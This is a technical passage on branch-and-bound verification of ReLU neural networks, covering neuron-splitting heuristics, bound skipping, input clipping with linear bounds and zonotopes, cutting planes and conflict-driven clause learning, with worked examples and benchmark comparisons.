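Bunel and colleagues tested this on two convolutional digit classifiers with 784 inputs, one with 1,226 ReLUs and the other with 4,804. Within 100 seconds, BaBSB solved some of the easy properties, but many fewer than a MIP solver did. BaBSR, which splits ReLUs, did better than the MIP solver. Splitting ReLUs was not enough by itself, since Planet, Reluplex and a method that recomputed every bound with linear programs also split ReLUs and solved no properties in that time. BaBSR's advantage came from combining bounds that were quick to compute with a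 good choice of which neuron to split.

Which kind of split works better depends on more than the number of inputs. In the same study, ReLU splits also did better on small artificial networks that had 5 to 25 inputs and strongly correlated neurons within each layer.

The search can also cut the input space along a slanted plane, so that a chosen neuron is on in one part and off in the other. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, does this to solve the max(x, y) problem. It changes the coordinates so that the cut becomes a side of a new box, then runs ordinary bound propagation. On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than a standard input-splitting tool in 93.5% of cases. In one case it proved the property with 64 safe regions instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because each cut requires solving linear programs to find the new limits.

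### Choosing which neuron to split

The most reliable way to choose a split is to try splitting on every unstable neuron, bound both halves each time, and keep the best split. With thousands of neurons this takes too long, so verifiers estimate the gain from each split instead.

BaBSR estimates it for all neurons in one backward pass. For a neuron with limits l and u and constant term b, let v be how much the linear bound falls when the neuron's output rises by one, and let λ = u/(u − l). The score is

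|min(λvb, (λ − 1)vb) − ul/(u − l) · max(v, 0)|.

The last term is the height of the triangle times its effect on the margin, and splitting the neuron removes this term. The first term estimates how the neuron's constant changes the bound when the neuron is switched off or on, and uses the worse of the two cases. In the two-neuron network, b = 0, v = 1, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so both score 1 and either is a good choice.

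The score ignores how splitting one neuron changes the limits on others, so it is a poor guide when neurons are strongly correlated. BaBSR was among the worst of the ReLU-splitting methods on the correlated networks. It also lost its lead over the MIP solver on the hardest properties of the smaller digit classifier. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the estimates become unreliable after many splits.

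One improvement, filtered smart branching (FSB), uses the quick score to shortlist neurons and then computes real bounds for those. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced it in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). Their full system cut average verification times by factors of up to 50, though it also used faster bounds that ran on a graphics processor. FSB is now the default in α,β-CROWN, according to *Closing the Loop*.

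FSB looks one split ahead. In July 2026 Davis and colleagues extended this to two, so that the verifier tries a split, then a further split in each half, and scores the outcome. As this is slow, they do it only for the first five levels of the search, where a bad choice affects everything below. In Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons become stable. If a split stabilises p neurons in one half and q in the other, the score is

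pq/(p + q + 1).

A split that stabilises five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. Balanced splits score higher because the search has to finish both halves.

Trial splits can also produce facts that hold without any split. If a neuron's input is at least 0.2 in one half and at least 0.5 in the other, it is at least 0.2 everywhere, so the neuron is always on. Marabou uses this technique. Davis and colleagues left it out of α,β-CROWN, where a neuron's limits can become looser after a split.

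The largest gain was on a benchmark of 235 problems based on activation patterns, where Marabou with BaBSR solved 47 instead of 30. That result looks fragile, since changing a depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the count to 36. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved at most one more problem per benchmark than FSB, but it was 15% to 24% faster on the safe instances that needed branching. The extra work is worthwhile mainly on hard problems. In Marabou, it slowed one easy instance from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds but sped up one hard instance from 538 to 66 seconds.

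DRG-BaB, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, takes its guidance from the spurious counterexample instead of from trial splits. Its score for a neuron is the size of the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound times the gap between the upper line and the real ReLU at that point. Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with two neurons of equal weight:

| Neuron | Limits | Input at the spurious point | Upper line there | ReLU there | Gap |
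|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | −2 to 18 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Narrow | −4 to 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

A rule that picks the neuron with the widest range would split the wide one, although the narrow one contributes twice the error. This is a fair argument against using width but a weaker one against BaBSR, because the triangles' heights are 1.8 and 2.0, so with b = 0 BaBSR would also pick the narrow neuron. BaBSR differs from choosing by error when a neuron has a tall triangle but the spurious point lies near one of its ends, where the gap is small.

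Li and colleagues compared the rules inside α,β-CROWN. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the mean time in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

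A few very hard instances dominate these means. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB needed no more branches than BaBSR in 83% of cases, yet its mean is much higher. Its median time was the lowest or tied for lowest on all four networks. FSB had the lowest mean number of branches on all four and a lower mean time on three. DRG-BaB therefore looks like the better choice for typical instances and FSB for hard ones.

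An ablation shows that the coefficients have to come from the linear bound. When Li and colleagues replaced them with the network's real gradients, the mean number of branches on the Deep network rose from 8 to more than 300,000. The real gradient is zero for any neuron that is off at the spurious point, so it misses those that still loosen the bound.

### When a bound is worth computing

Suppose an attacker divides the perturbation set into n small regions and runs an attack in each, at a cost of A per region. Computing a bound first costs B per region and prunes a share p of them. The total cost changes from nA to nB + (1 − p)nA, so bounding saves time only if

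B < pA.

For example, an attack with 1,000 gradient steps takes about 1,000 gradient computations. If a bound takes as much computation as 50 of them, it reduces the total computation when it prunes more than 5% of the regions. A bound that takes more computation than the attack never reduces the total in this setting, however tight it is.

Bounding a larger region can save more time. If it contains k of the small regions, one bound can make k attacks unnecessary, so the condition becomes B < pkA. But p is usually lower for large regions because their bounds are looser. The condition applies only to the time spent looking for an attack. A proof of safety requires bounding the regions anyway, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a region is safe.

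In branch and bound, the search can't discard a region whose bound is negative. Computing that bound provides an attack candidate and some guidance for the next split, but is otherwise wasted work. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced BMiner, a verifier that tries to skip subproblems with negative bounds. Along a path of successive splits, the bound usually rises until it becomes positive. An ordinary search computes the bound after every split, while BMiner makes several splits at once and looks for the depth where this happens.

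One version of BMiner jumps ahead by 1, 2, 4 and 8 splits until the bound is positive, then narrows down the exact depth by repeated halving. The other extrapolates. If the bound is p₀ before any split and p after t splits, and it keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach zero after

t · p₀/(p₀ − p) splits.

With p₀ = −10 and p = −6 after four splits, the next depth to try is 10.

Skipping bounds is safe because a positive bound proves its region safe even if the search skipped the bounds before it. BMiner must still go back and examine the other half of every split, which limits the possible savings. When every split has two halves, the search prunes exactly one more subproblem than it splits, so skipping the bound on every split subproblem would save only about half of the bounds if the tree stays the same.

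The measured savings are within that limit. On 500 problems across five image classifiers, the extrapolating version reduced average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN. The best case was a 44.7% reduction, and the worst was a 16.7% increase. The version with doubling jumps saved only about 4%. The gains come from long paths, where there is more to skip. The assumption that bounds rise steadily held on about 98% of paths for four networks but on only 72% for the fifth.

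BMiner is much better at proving safety than at finding attacks. Its extrapolating version proved 373 of the 500 problems safe and found attacks on 12. Oliva, a verifier that starts with the subproblems it judges most likely to contain an attack, proved only 284 safe but found attacks on 44.

### The worst case

In the worst case, the number of regions that the search has to examine grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons N, up to the limit of 2^N activation patterns. The two-neuron network can be extended to show this. Take m copies, each with its own two inputs, and let the margin be

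2m + 0.1 − (the sum of all 2m ReLU outputs).

Each copy's outputs add up to at most 2, so the lowest margin is 0.1 and the network is safe. But the linear bound is 1.0 lower for every copy the search has not resolved, so it stays negative until the search has resolved them all. One copy requires three pruned regions, as in the example above, and m copies require 3^m. With 20 copies, or 40 neurons, that is about 3.5 billion regions.

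A better bound avoids this, since applying the joint constraint on both neurons to each copy proves the whole network safe without a split. But no known bound is both fast to compute and tight on every network, and there is a general reason not to expect one. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that always decided quickly whether an attack exists would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which is possible only if P = NP, an open question.

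## How the safe part of an undecided region is cut away

In the search described so far, a positive bound removes a whole subproblem and a negative bound removes nothing. But the verifier has more than a single number. It has a linear function with f(x) ≥ a·x + c throughout the region, and wherever that function is positive, the margin is positive too. Any attack must therefore lie where

a·x + c ≤ 0.

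The search can drop the rest of the region, even though the bound for the region as a whole is negative.

On the two-neuron network, the bound over the whole box is 0.5 − x₁. It is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so three quarters of the box contain no attack. In the remaining quarter, where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, both neurons' inputs range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2. The height of each triangle falls from 1 to 0.4, and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. Bounding this part again gives

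f ≥ 2.5 − [0.8(x₁ + x₂) + 0.4] − [0.8(x₁ − x₂) + 0.4] = 1.7 − 1.6x₁,

which is at least 0.1. Two bounds have proved the network safe without a split, where the ordinary search had to examine five subproblems.

A smaller margin takes more rounds. If the constant is 2.1 instead of 2.5, the lowest margin is 0.1. The first four bounds move the left edge of the remaining box from −1 to 0.1, 0.62, 0.87 and 0.99, and the fifth proves the rest of the box safe.

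The part that remains encloses the preimage of the wrong answers, which is the set of all inputs that produce them. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) mention a 2021 method by Yang and colleagues that refines spurious regions, and work on bounding preimages by Kotha and colleagues (2023) and by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2024). Koller and colleagues say these earlier methods solve linear or mixed-integer programs. The two methods below don't need a solver for such programs.

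### Shrinking the box

Clip-and-Verify, the 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN, has a fast version and a more exact one. The fast version, relaxed clipping, keeps the region a box. For each input i, it sets every other input to the end of its range that makes a·x + c smallest, then solves for the value of x_i at which the function reaches zero:

v_i = −(c + the sum over j ≠ i of the smallest value of a_j x_j) / a_i.

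v_i is a new upper limit on x_i if a_i is positive, and a new lower limit if a_i is negative. The old limit stays if it was already tighter. In the example, a = (−1, 0) and c = 0.5, so v₁ = 0.5 is the new lower limit on x₁, and x₂ keeps its full range.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a single constraint, this gives the smallest box containing every point that satisfies it. The number of operations grows linearly with the number of inputs. After clipping, the verifier minimises its stored linear functions for the hidden neurons over the smaller box, without repeating back-substitution.

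The formula also shows when clipping fails. Suppose the linear function's minimum over the region is −s, and input i has a range of width w_i. The share of that range left after clipping is

s / (w_i |a_i|),

or all of it if this ratio is 1 or more. In the example, the share is 0.5/(2 × 1), or one quarter. The product w_i|a_i| is the change in the linear function when input i alone crosses its range, so clipping only works along inputs whose individual effect is larger than the shortfall s. With five inputs, one of them may well have that much effect. In a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, each pixel value usually has a tiny effect, so the bound has to be almost positive before clipping removes anything. Zhou and colleagues also list high-dimensional inputs as a weakness of relaxed clipping.

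This happens quickly in a network made of m copies of the two-neuron example, where the margin is 2m + 0.1 minus all the ReLU outputs. The network's first bound is 0.1 minus the sum of the copies' x₁ inputs. Clipping removes 55% of the range of x₁ with one copy and 5% of each x₁ range with two. With three or more copies it removes nothing, because the smallest box around the remaining region is the original box, even though the constraint still rules out slightly more than half of the box by volume.

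### Tightening individual neurons

Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself instead of replacing it with a box. Its task is to find the lowest value of a neuron's linear function a·x + c over the points of the box that satisfy some constraint g·x + h ≤ 0. Like β-CROWN, it uses a multiplier β ≥ 0:

D(β) = min over the box of [a·x + c + β(g·x + h)].

Again, every β gives a valid lower bound. β-CROWN searches for the best β by gradient steps, but with a single constraint the verifier can compute it exactly. D(β) is made up of straight segments whose slope falls as β grows. The slope changes only where the coefficient of some input j changes sign, at β = −a_j/g_j. The verifier sorts these values of β and picks the one where D stops rising. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as filling a knapsack with divisible goods in order of value per unit of weight.

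They illustrate the difference between the two versions with

f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), where z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

for x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The aim is to prove f ≥ 0 in the subproblem z₁ ≤ 0.

| | Highest z₁ | Highest z₂ | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 22 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Relaxed clipping | 2 | −2.71 | −2 |
| Complete clipping | 0 | −3 | 0 |

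Relaxed clipping reduces the box to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7, which still contains points with z₁ above zero, but complete clipping excludes them. For z₂, D bends at β = 1/7 and β = 5 and stops rising at the second, which gives z₂ an exact maximum of −3. Both ReLUs are therefore off, and f is zero throughout the subproblem.

This example makes the advantage look larger than it is. Relaxed clipping already shows that the second ReLU is off, and an ordinary ReLU split fixes the first one to off. A verifier that uses both facts doesn't need complete clipping to finish the proof.

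When there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier. The verifier uses coordinate ascent, adjusting one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed, and solves each step exactly. This may not find the best combination, but the bound is valid whenever the verifier stops. General-purpose solvers don't always give a valid bound when stopped early. Zhou and colleagues also tried PDLP, a linear-programming solver from Google that can run on graphics processors. It failed to return a usable bound in 81% of calls when limited to one iteration, and in 38% when limited to 20.

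Complete clipping doesn't help with three or more copies of the two-neuron network either. One copy's x₁ can still be −1 as long as the other copies' x₁ values are large enough to satisfy the constraint, so no neuron's limits improve. The method works best when a neuron's linear function aligns closely with the constraints.

### Where the constraints come from

When the search splits on inputs, the constraint is the output bound the verifier has just computed. Clipping can happen before or after the next split. Zhou and colleagues found that clipping after the split usually removes more. Both halves inherit the linear function, and because one input now has a narrower range, that function can rule out more values of the other inputs.

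If an attack has to meet several conditions at once, each condition gives a constraint, and the verifier can apply all the constraints together. It can't do this with rival classes, because an attack only has to raise one rival's score above the correct class's, so a region that is safe against one rival may contain an attack that succeeds with another. The verifier has to clip separately for each rival or keep every point where any rival might still score above the correct class.

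ReLU splits also give linear constraints on the input. In a deep network, the condition z ≥ 0 is not linear in the input x, but the verifier has a linear function U with z ≤ U(x), so any input with z ≥ 0 must also satisfy U(x) ≥ 0. For z ≤ 0, the verifier uses the lower linear function L, with L(x) ≤ z, to get the constraint L(x) ≤ 0. It stores both functions for every unstable neuron at the start, so a subproblem 20 splits deep has 20 constraints without further back-substitution.

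### What clipping saves when the property holds

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping with input splits on three benchmarks: lsnc (stability of neural network controllers), acasxu (aircraft collision-avoidance networks), and nn4sys (networks for databases and video streaming). The table gives the total subproblems and time over the instances that each version proved safe.

| Version | lsnc | acasxu | nn4sys |
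|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million, 115 s | 7.2 million, 281 s | 4.4 million, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed, before the split | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s |
| Relaxed, after the split | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s |
| Complete | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.5 million, 169 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

All versions proved the same number of instances, except that clipping added one on acasxu (139 instead of 138).

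The savings in time are much smaller than the savings in subproblems. On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96.3% of the subproblems but only 27% of the time, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys it removed 51.8% of the subproblems and took 80% longer overall. If clipping removes a share q of the subproblems, it saves time only when each of the others takes less than

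1/(1 − q)

times as long as before. That limit is about 27 for lsnc but only 2.1 for nn4sys, where the real factor was 3.7. Relaxed clipping did better on this test, and it reduced the total time on all three benchmarks.

Most of the gain on acasxu comes from very few instances. Without clipping, one instance accounted for 5.5 million of the 7.2 million subproblems. Complete clipping reduced that instance's subproblems to 112,000 and its time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds. Another instance timed out without clipping and took 6.9 seconds with it. On the easier instances, complete clipping halved the average number of subproblems, but the average time rose from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds.

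The strongest results are on harder control problems, where the verifier has to cover a large range of physical states instead of a small box around one input. α,β-CROWN alone could not prove a two-dimensional quadrotor controller stable within three days. It finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and almost 1.5 billion subproblems.

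Clipping also helps with ReLU splits on image classifiers, where the verifier applies complete clipping to the neurons that matter most. These are averages over the images that each version proved safe:

| Network | Subproblems without clipping | With clipping | Time without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network (CNN-A-Adv) | 12,621 | 1,037 | 5.3 s | 1.4 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,536 | 153 | 8.2 s | 6.6 s |
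| TinyImageNet | 831 | 188 | 8.7 s | 9.5 s |
| Vision transformer | 150 | 85 | 22.0 s | 10.8 s |

The version with clipping also proved more images safe on every network except the first. The extra images are probably harder, which would raise its averages, so the table may understate the reduction from clipping on those networks.

Clipping every neuron usually slows the search on image networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, clipping the top 20 neurons per layer reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462 and left the time almost unchanged at 4.2 seconds. Clipping every neuron reduced the average to 1,882 but took 8.2 seconds. Zhou and colleagues choose which neurons to clip by reusing part of the BaBSR splitting score. On CIFAR-100, verification took 24.3 seconds per instance with 20 neurons per layer chosen by this score, and 29.1 with 20 chosen at random. On lsnc, however,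 the total time fell steadily as more neurons were clipped, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 with all of them.

Memory also limits complete clipping, which needs space proportional to the number of subproblems in a batch times the number of neurons in the largest layer times the number of constraints.

### Working backwards through a zonotope

Koller and colleagues make the same kind of cut with zonotopes, in a verifier called CORA. Each term of a zonotope has a factor between −1 and 1, and the input and the output share their first factors, so a condition on the output is also a condition on the input. Their paper is titled *Out of the Shadows* because every set in the network is a projection, or shadow, of the same high-dimensional cube of factors. Only the direction of the projection changes from layer to layer.

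Let the output be y = c_y + G_in β + G_err e, where the factors β describe the input and the factors e describe the approximation errors of the ReLUs. Let the unsafe outputs be those with Ay ≤ b. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

A G_in β ≤ b − A c_y − A G_err e.

The errors e are unknown, so the method takes the values that make the right-hand side largest. Every unsafe input then satisfies Cβ ≤ d, with

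C = A G_in
d = b − A c_y + (the row sums of |A G_err|).

For the two-neuron network, the margin's zonotope is 1.5 − x₁ − 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, and the unsafe condition is f ≤ 0. So C = (−1, 0) and d = 0 − 1.5 + 1 = −0.5, which gives x₁ ≥ 0.5, the same cut as before.

The method can then propagate the smaller set through the network again, get a tighter output set and cut once more. In the example, the second zonotope has a minimum of 0.1, so the proof is complete. CORA applies eight rounds of this refinement to each new subproblem.

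Finding the exact limits of the remaining set requires solving two linear programs per dimension. CORA instead solves for one factor at a time, with the others set to the most favourable ends of their ranges, which is the same rule as relaxed clipping. On 45 acasxu instances, this rule needed an average of 277.6 subproblems and 1.0 seconds, compared with 277.0 subproblems and 823 seconds for exact limits.

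The two methods start from different linear bounds. Standard zonotopes cannot tune the lower slope as α-CROWN does, so their cuts can be weaker when a ReLU has a positive weight in the margin. However, every step of Koller and colleagues' method is a matrix operation, so CORA can process a large batch of subproblems at once. On sentence classifiers, moving from a CPU to a GPU with batches of 1,024 reduced the longest verification time from 14.7 to 1.5 seconds.

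The choice of which input or neuron to split matters at least as much as the refinement. CORA ranks inputs and neurons by how strongly they affect the size of the output zonotope. When Koller and colleagues replaced this ranking with one based on the network's ordinary gradient, the average number of subproblems on acasxu rose from 620 to 8,581, with refinement on in both cases. Switching refinement off raised the average less, from 652 to 1,611.

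### When the region contains an attack

Clipping removes only points that are proven safe, so it can never empty a region that contains an adversarial example. It can make the example easier to find by shrinking the region to search. Lowering the constant in the two-neuron network from 2.5 to 1.9 creates adversarial examples near the edge x₁ = 1, and they fill 2.6% of the box. After five cuts, only the part with x₁ above 0.82 remains, and adversarial examples fill 28% of it, so a random point from the remaining region is about eleven times as likely to be one.

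Several bounds together can isolate an attack that each of them misses. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

g = −0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x = −0.1 + 0.5|x|.

The bound is −0.1 − 0.5x with a lower slope of 0 and −0.1 + 0.5x with a slope of 1. Their minimisers, x = 1 and x = −1, are both spurious. But the first bound proves every x < −0.2 safe and the second proves every x > 0.2 safe, which leaves −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.2. Every point strictly between those limits is an attack. If x is replaced by x₁ + x₂, the same two constraints leave a diagonal strip, and relaxed clipping removes nothing because the smallest box around the strip is the whole square.

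These examples show only that clipping could help an attacker. Zhou and colleagues report subproblem counts and times only for instances that the verifier proved safe, so these results are no evidence that clipping finds adversarial examples sooner.

Koller and colleagues do count attacks separately. CORA generates a candidate without using a gradient. It sets each factor to the end of its range that pushes the output furthest towards the unsafe set, then runs the network on the corresponding input. The next table compares CORA with and without refinement on eight benchmarks from the 2024 verification competition. The average number of subproblems is calculated only over instances that both versions solved, including both safe and attackable ones.

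| Benchmark | Attacks found | Proofs | Average subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| cora (images) | 54 → 128 | 18 → 18 | 3.5 → 1 |
| safenlp (sentences) | 575 → 652 | 298 → 311 | 4,402 → 1,529 |
| metaroom (camera movement) | 3 → 7 | 90 → 90 | 18.8 → 18.5 |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 47 → 47 | 138 → 138 | 1,611 → 652 |
| collins-rul-cnn (aircraft maintenance) | 32 → 32 | 30 → 30 | 3.5 → 1.5 |
| dist-shift (altered digits) | 8 → 8 | 63 → 63 | 64.8 → 6.4 |
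| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 1 → 1 | 59 → 59 | 38.0 → 31.5 |
| tllverifybench (lattice networks) | 17 → 17 | 15 → 15 | 118 → 111 |

Refinement added 155 attacks but only 13 proofs. This is surprising because the method works by proving parts of a region safe, and the experiment doesn't fully explain it. The smaller sets may yield better attack candidates, or the search may reach attacks before the time limit that it would otherwise have missed. The cora benchmark has short time limits by design, and on the instances that both versions solved, refinement cut the average time from 4.9 to 0.1 seconds. But on tllverifybench, whose networks have only two inputs, refinement removed few subproblems and the average time rose from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds.

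The extra attacks only brought CORA level with other verifiers. In the 2024 competition, α,β-CROWN, which did not yet have clipping, found 134 attacks on the cora benchmark, 659 on safenlp and 7 on metaroom.

In another test on safenlp, Koller and colleagues compared their candidates with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step relative of PGD. Within the first 50 iterations of the search, their candidates exposed 647 attacks and the gradient method exposed 257, so their candidates found about 2.5 times as many. (The paper's text gives the gain as 60.3%, but that is how much lower the gradient method's count was.) The fast gradient sign method is much weaker than PGD with many steps and restarts, so the test doesn't show that zonotope candidates beat a stronger attack.

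Both methods took part in the 2025 competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report these totals for the top four tools on the regular benchmarks:

| Tool | Place | Attacks found | Reported proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, with clipping | 1 | 1,082 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,055 | 1,382 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,018 | 1,074 |
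| CORA, with refinement | 4 | 946 | 926 |

The competition compares whole tools, so it can't show how much clipping or refinement contributed. α,β-CROWN was already best or joint best on all eight of the 2024 benchmarks above.

One benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests the search for attacks directly. Each of its 50 instances contains an adversarial example, in some cases deliberately placed where PGD is unlikely to find it. α,β-CROWN found an adversarial example in all 50. CORA found none and wrongly reported 18 instances safe, so at most 908 of its 926 reported proofs are correct. Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether refinement or some other part of CORA caused the errors.

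## How one closed branch rules out others

When branch and bound prunes a subproblem, it has proved that no attack produces that combination of ReLU states. The basic search does not reuse this fact, although it holds for the whole perturbation set and so applies in every other branch.

In the two-neuron network f = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), one pruned subproblem had the first neuron on and the second off. Written as a logical clause, the fact is that every attack has

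first neuron off OR second neuron on.

The same fact can be a linear inequality on the yes-or-no variables of the MIP encoding, where a_i is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. Here it is a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0, which fails only when a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. In general, if the pruned subproblem had the neurons in P on and those in N off, the inequality is

(sum of a_i over P) − (sum of a_i over N) ≤ |P| − 1.

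The left side reaches |P| only when every listed neuron has the state it had in the pruned subproblem, so the inequality excludes only that combination of states. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut.

### Dropping the conditions a proof does not need

In the pruned subproblem, the second neuron is off and outputs zero. The first neuron's output is at most 2 anywhere in the box, so the margin is at least 0.5 whether or not the first neuron is on. The verifier can therefore drop the condition on the first neuron and keep the stronger cut a₂ = 1, which requires the second neuron to be on in any attack.

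This cut removes the half of the box where x₁ < x₂. The points there are real inputs, which the network processes with its second neuron off. A cut in integer programming normally may not remove any feasible solution, but this one may because the verifier has proved that every input it removes has a positive margin.

The cut changes what later bounds mean. If a bound computed with cuts is 0.7, the remaining inputs have a margin of at least 0.7, but the removed inputs are only known to have a margin above zero. This proves that the box contains no attack, but not that the margin is at least 0.7 everywhere.

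A cut that has not been shortened has no effect on the rest of its own search tree. Any two branches differ in the state of at least one split neuron, so every other branch already satisfies the clause.

For example, suppose we add a third input x₃ between −1 and 1 and subtract 0.1·ReLU(x₃) from the margin. This new neuron barely affects the margin, but if the search splits on it first, it has to close the same three regions twice, once with the third neuron off and once with it on, which takes 11 subproblems. The cuts from the first half apply only when the third neuron is off, so they have no effect in the second half.

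Dropping that condition lowers the three bounds from 0.5 to 0.4, which is still positive, so the shorter cuts are valid. The three cuts require the first neuron to be on, the second to be on, and at least one of them to be off. No activation pattern meets all three requirements, so the verifier can skip the second half. It computes nine bounds (six subproblems and three checks) instead of 11.

### Using cuts to tighten bounds

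A clause can prune a subproblem or fix a neuron's state. A linear cut can also raise the bound in a subproblem where the search has not yet split any of the cut's neurons.

Suppose the verifier starts with the region where both neurons of the original example are on. The lower bound on f there is 0.5, so the verifier prunes the region and gets the cut a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. The MIP encoding limits the two ReLU outputs to y₁ ≤ 2a₁ and y₂ ≤ 2a₂. Adding these and applying the cut gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, and therefore f ≥ 0.5 over the whole box, even if a₁ and a₂ can be fractions. Without the cut, the bound for the box was −0.5.

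Longer cuts are weaker. A cut that forbids k neurons from all being on still allows every a_i to equal (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two neurons but 0.95 for twenty.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, a version of bound propagation that accepts any linear cut on the neurons' inputs, outputs and yes-or-no variables. Each cut has its own multiplier, as each split does in β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN took its cuts from a general-purpose MIP solver, which limited it to fairly small networks. On image classifiers with 5 to 30 million parameters, the solver could not finish its first linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts.

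BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, gets its cuts from the search itself. After pruning a subproblem, it shortens the cut as follows:

1. Score each split by how much the bound rose when the search made it.
2. Drop the splits with scores in the lower half, except those with a multiplier above zero.
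3. Bound the larger region that results. If the bound is still positive, add the shorter cut to every open subproblem.

BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees before the main search, each with different splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all of them and can be useful in another even if it hasn't been shortened. The verifier then keeps the tree it has expanded most often, along with the cuts from every tree.

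The table gives the percentage of test images that each version proved safe. The automatic version turns MIP cuts and the extra trees on or off depending on the problem's size.

| Network | No cuts | MIP cuts | BICCOS cuts | Automatic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
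| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

On the MNIST network, BICCOS cuts closed the gap completely. On the two largest benchmarks, where the MIP solver did not help, they added six proofs on one and five on the other, out of 200 problems. MIP cuts can still be better on small networks. On a benchmark of 30 such problems, MIP cuts led to 25 proofs, BICCOS cuts alone to 22, and the automatic version to 26.

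The effect of BICCOS cuts on the size of the search varies a lot between networks. They reduced the average number of subproblems from 63,810 to 18,614 on the smaller CIFAR-10 network in the table, but only from 907 to 903 on TinyImageNet. On another CIFAR-10 network, the average rose from 1,566 to 26,609. BICCOS also proved more images safe there (55% instead of 51%), and the extra ones were probably hard, which may explain part of the rise.

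Shortening cuts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard problems, and growing the extra trees takes another 2 to 10. This extra time can outweigh the benefit when the time limit is short. The average time per proof rose from 3.5 to 5.6 seconds on MNIST but fell from 15.5 to 12.7 on CIFAR-100. Zhou, Brix and colleagues count only proofs, so their results don't show whether cuts help find attacks.

### Learning from conflicts

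NeuralSAT, the runner-up in the 2025 verification competition, treats the search as a logic problem. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes how it uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. These programs look for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of clauses. In NeuralSAT, a conflict is a combination of ReLU states that no adversarial example can produce.

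Suppose NeuralSAT already knows four things about any attack:

- If neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is on.
- If neuron 1 is on and neuron 5 is off, neuron 3 is on.
- If neuron 2 is on, neuron 4 is on.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are not both on.

The search turned neuron 5 off at its third decision and now turns neuron 1 on at its sixth. The first three rules then force neurons 2, 3 and 4 on, which violates the fourth rule. Forcing values this way is called unit propagation, and it needs no bound computation. NeuralSAT traces the contradiction back and derives that no attack has neuron 1 on and neuron 5 off. It then returns directly to the third decision, undoes everything after it and sets neuron 1 to off. An ordinary search would have gone back only one decision.

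NeuralSAT also restarts when the search seems stuck, after 300 subproblems or 50 seconds. It discards its decisions, keeps the learned clauses and splits the neurons in a different order, so even clauses that pruned nothing before may now prune branches.

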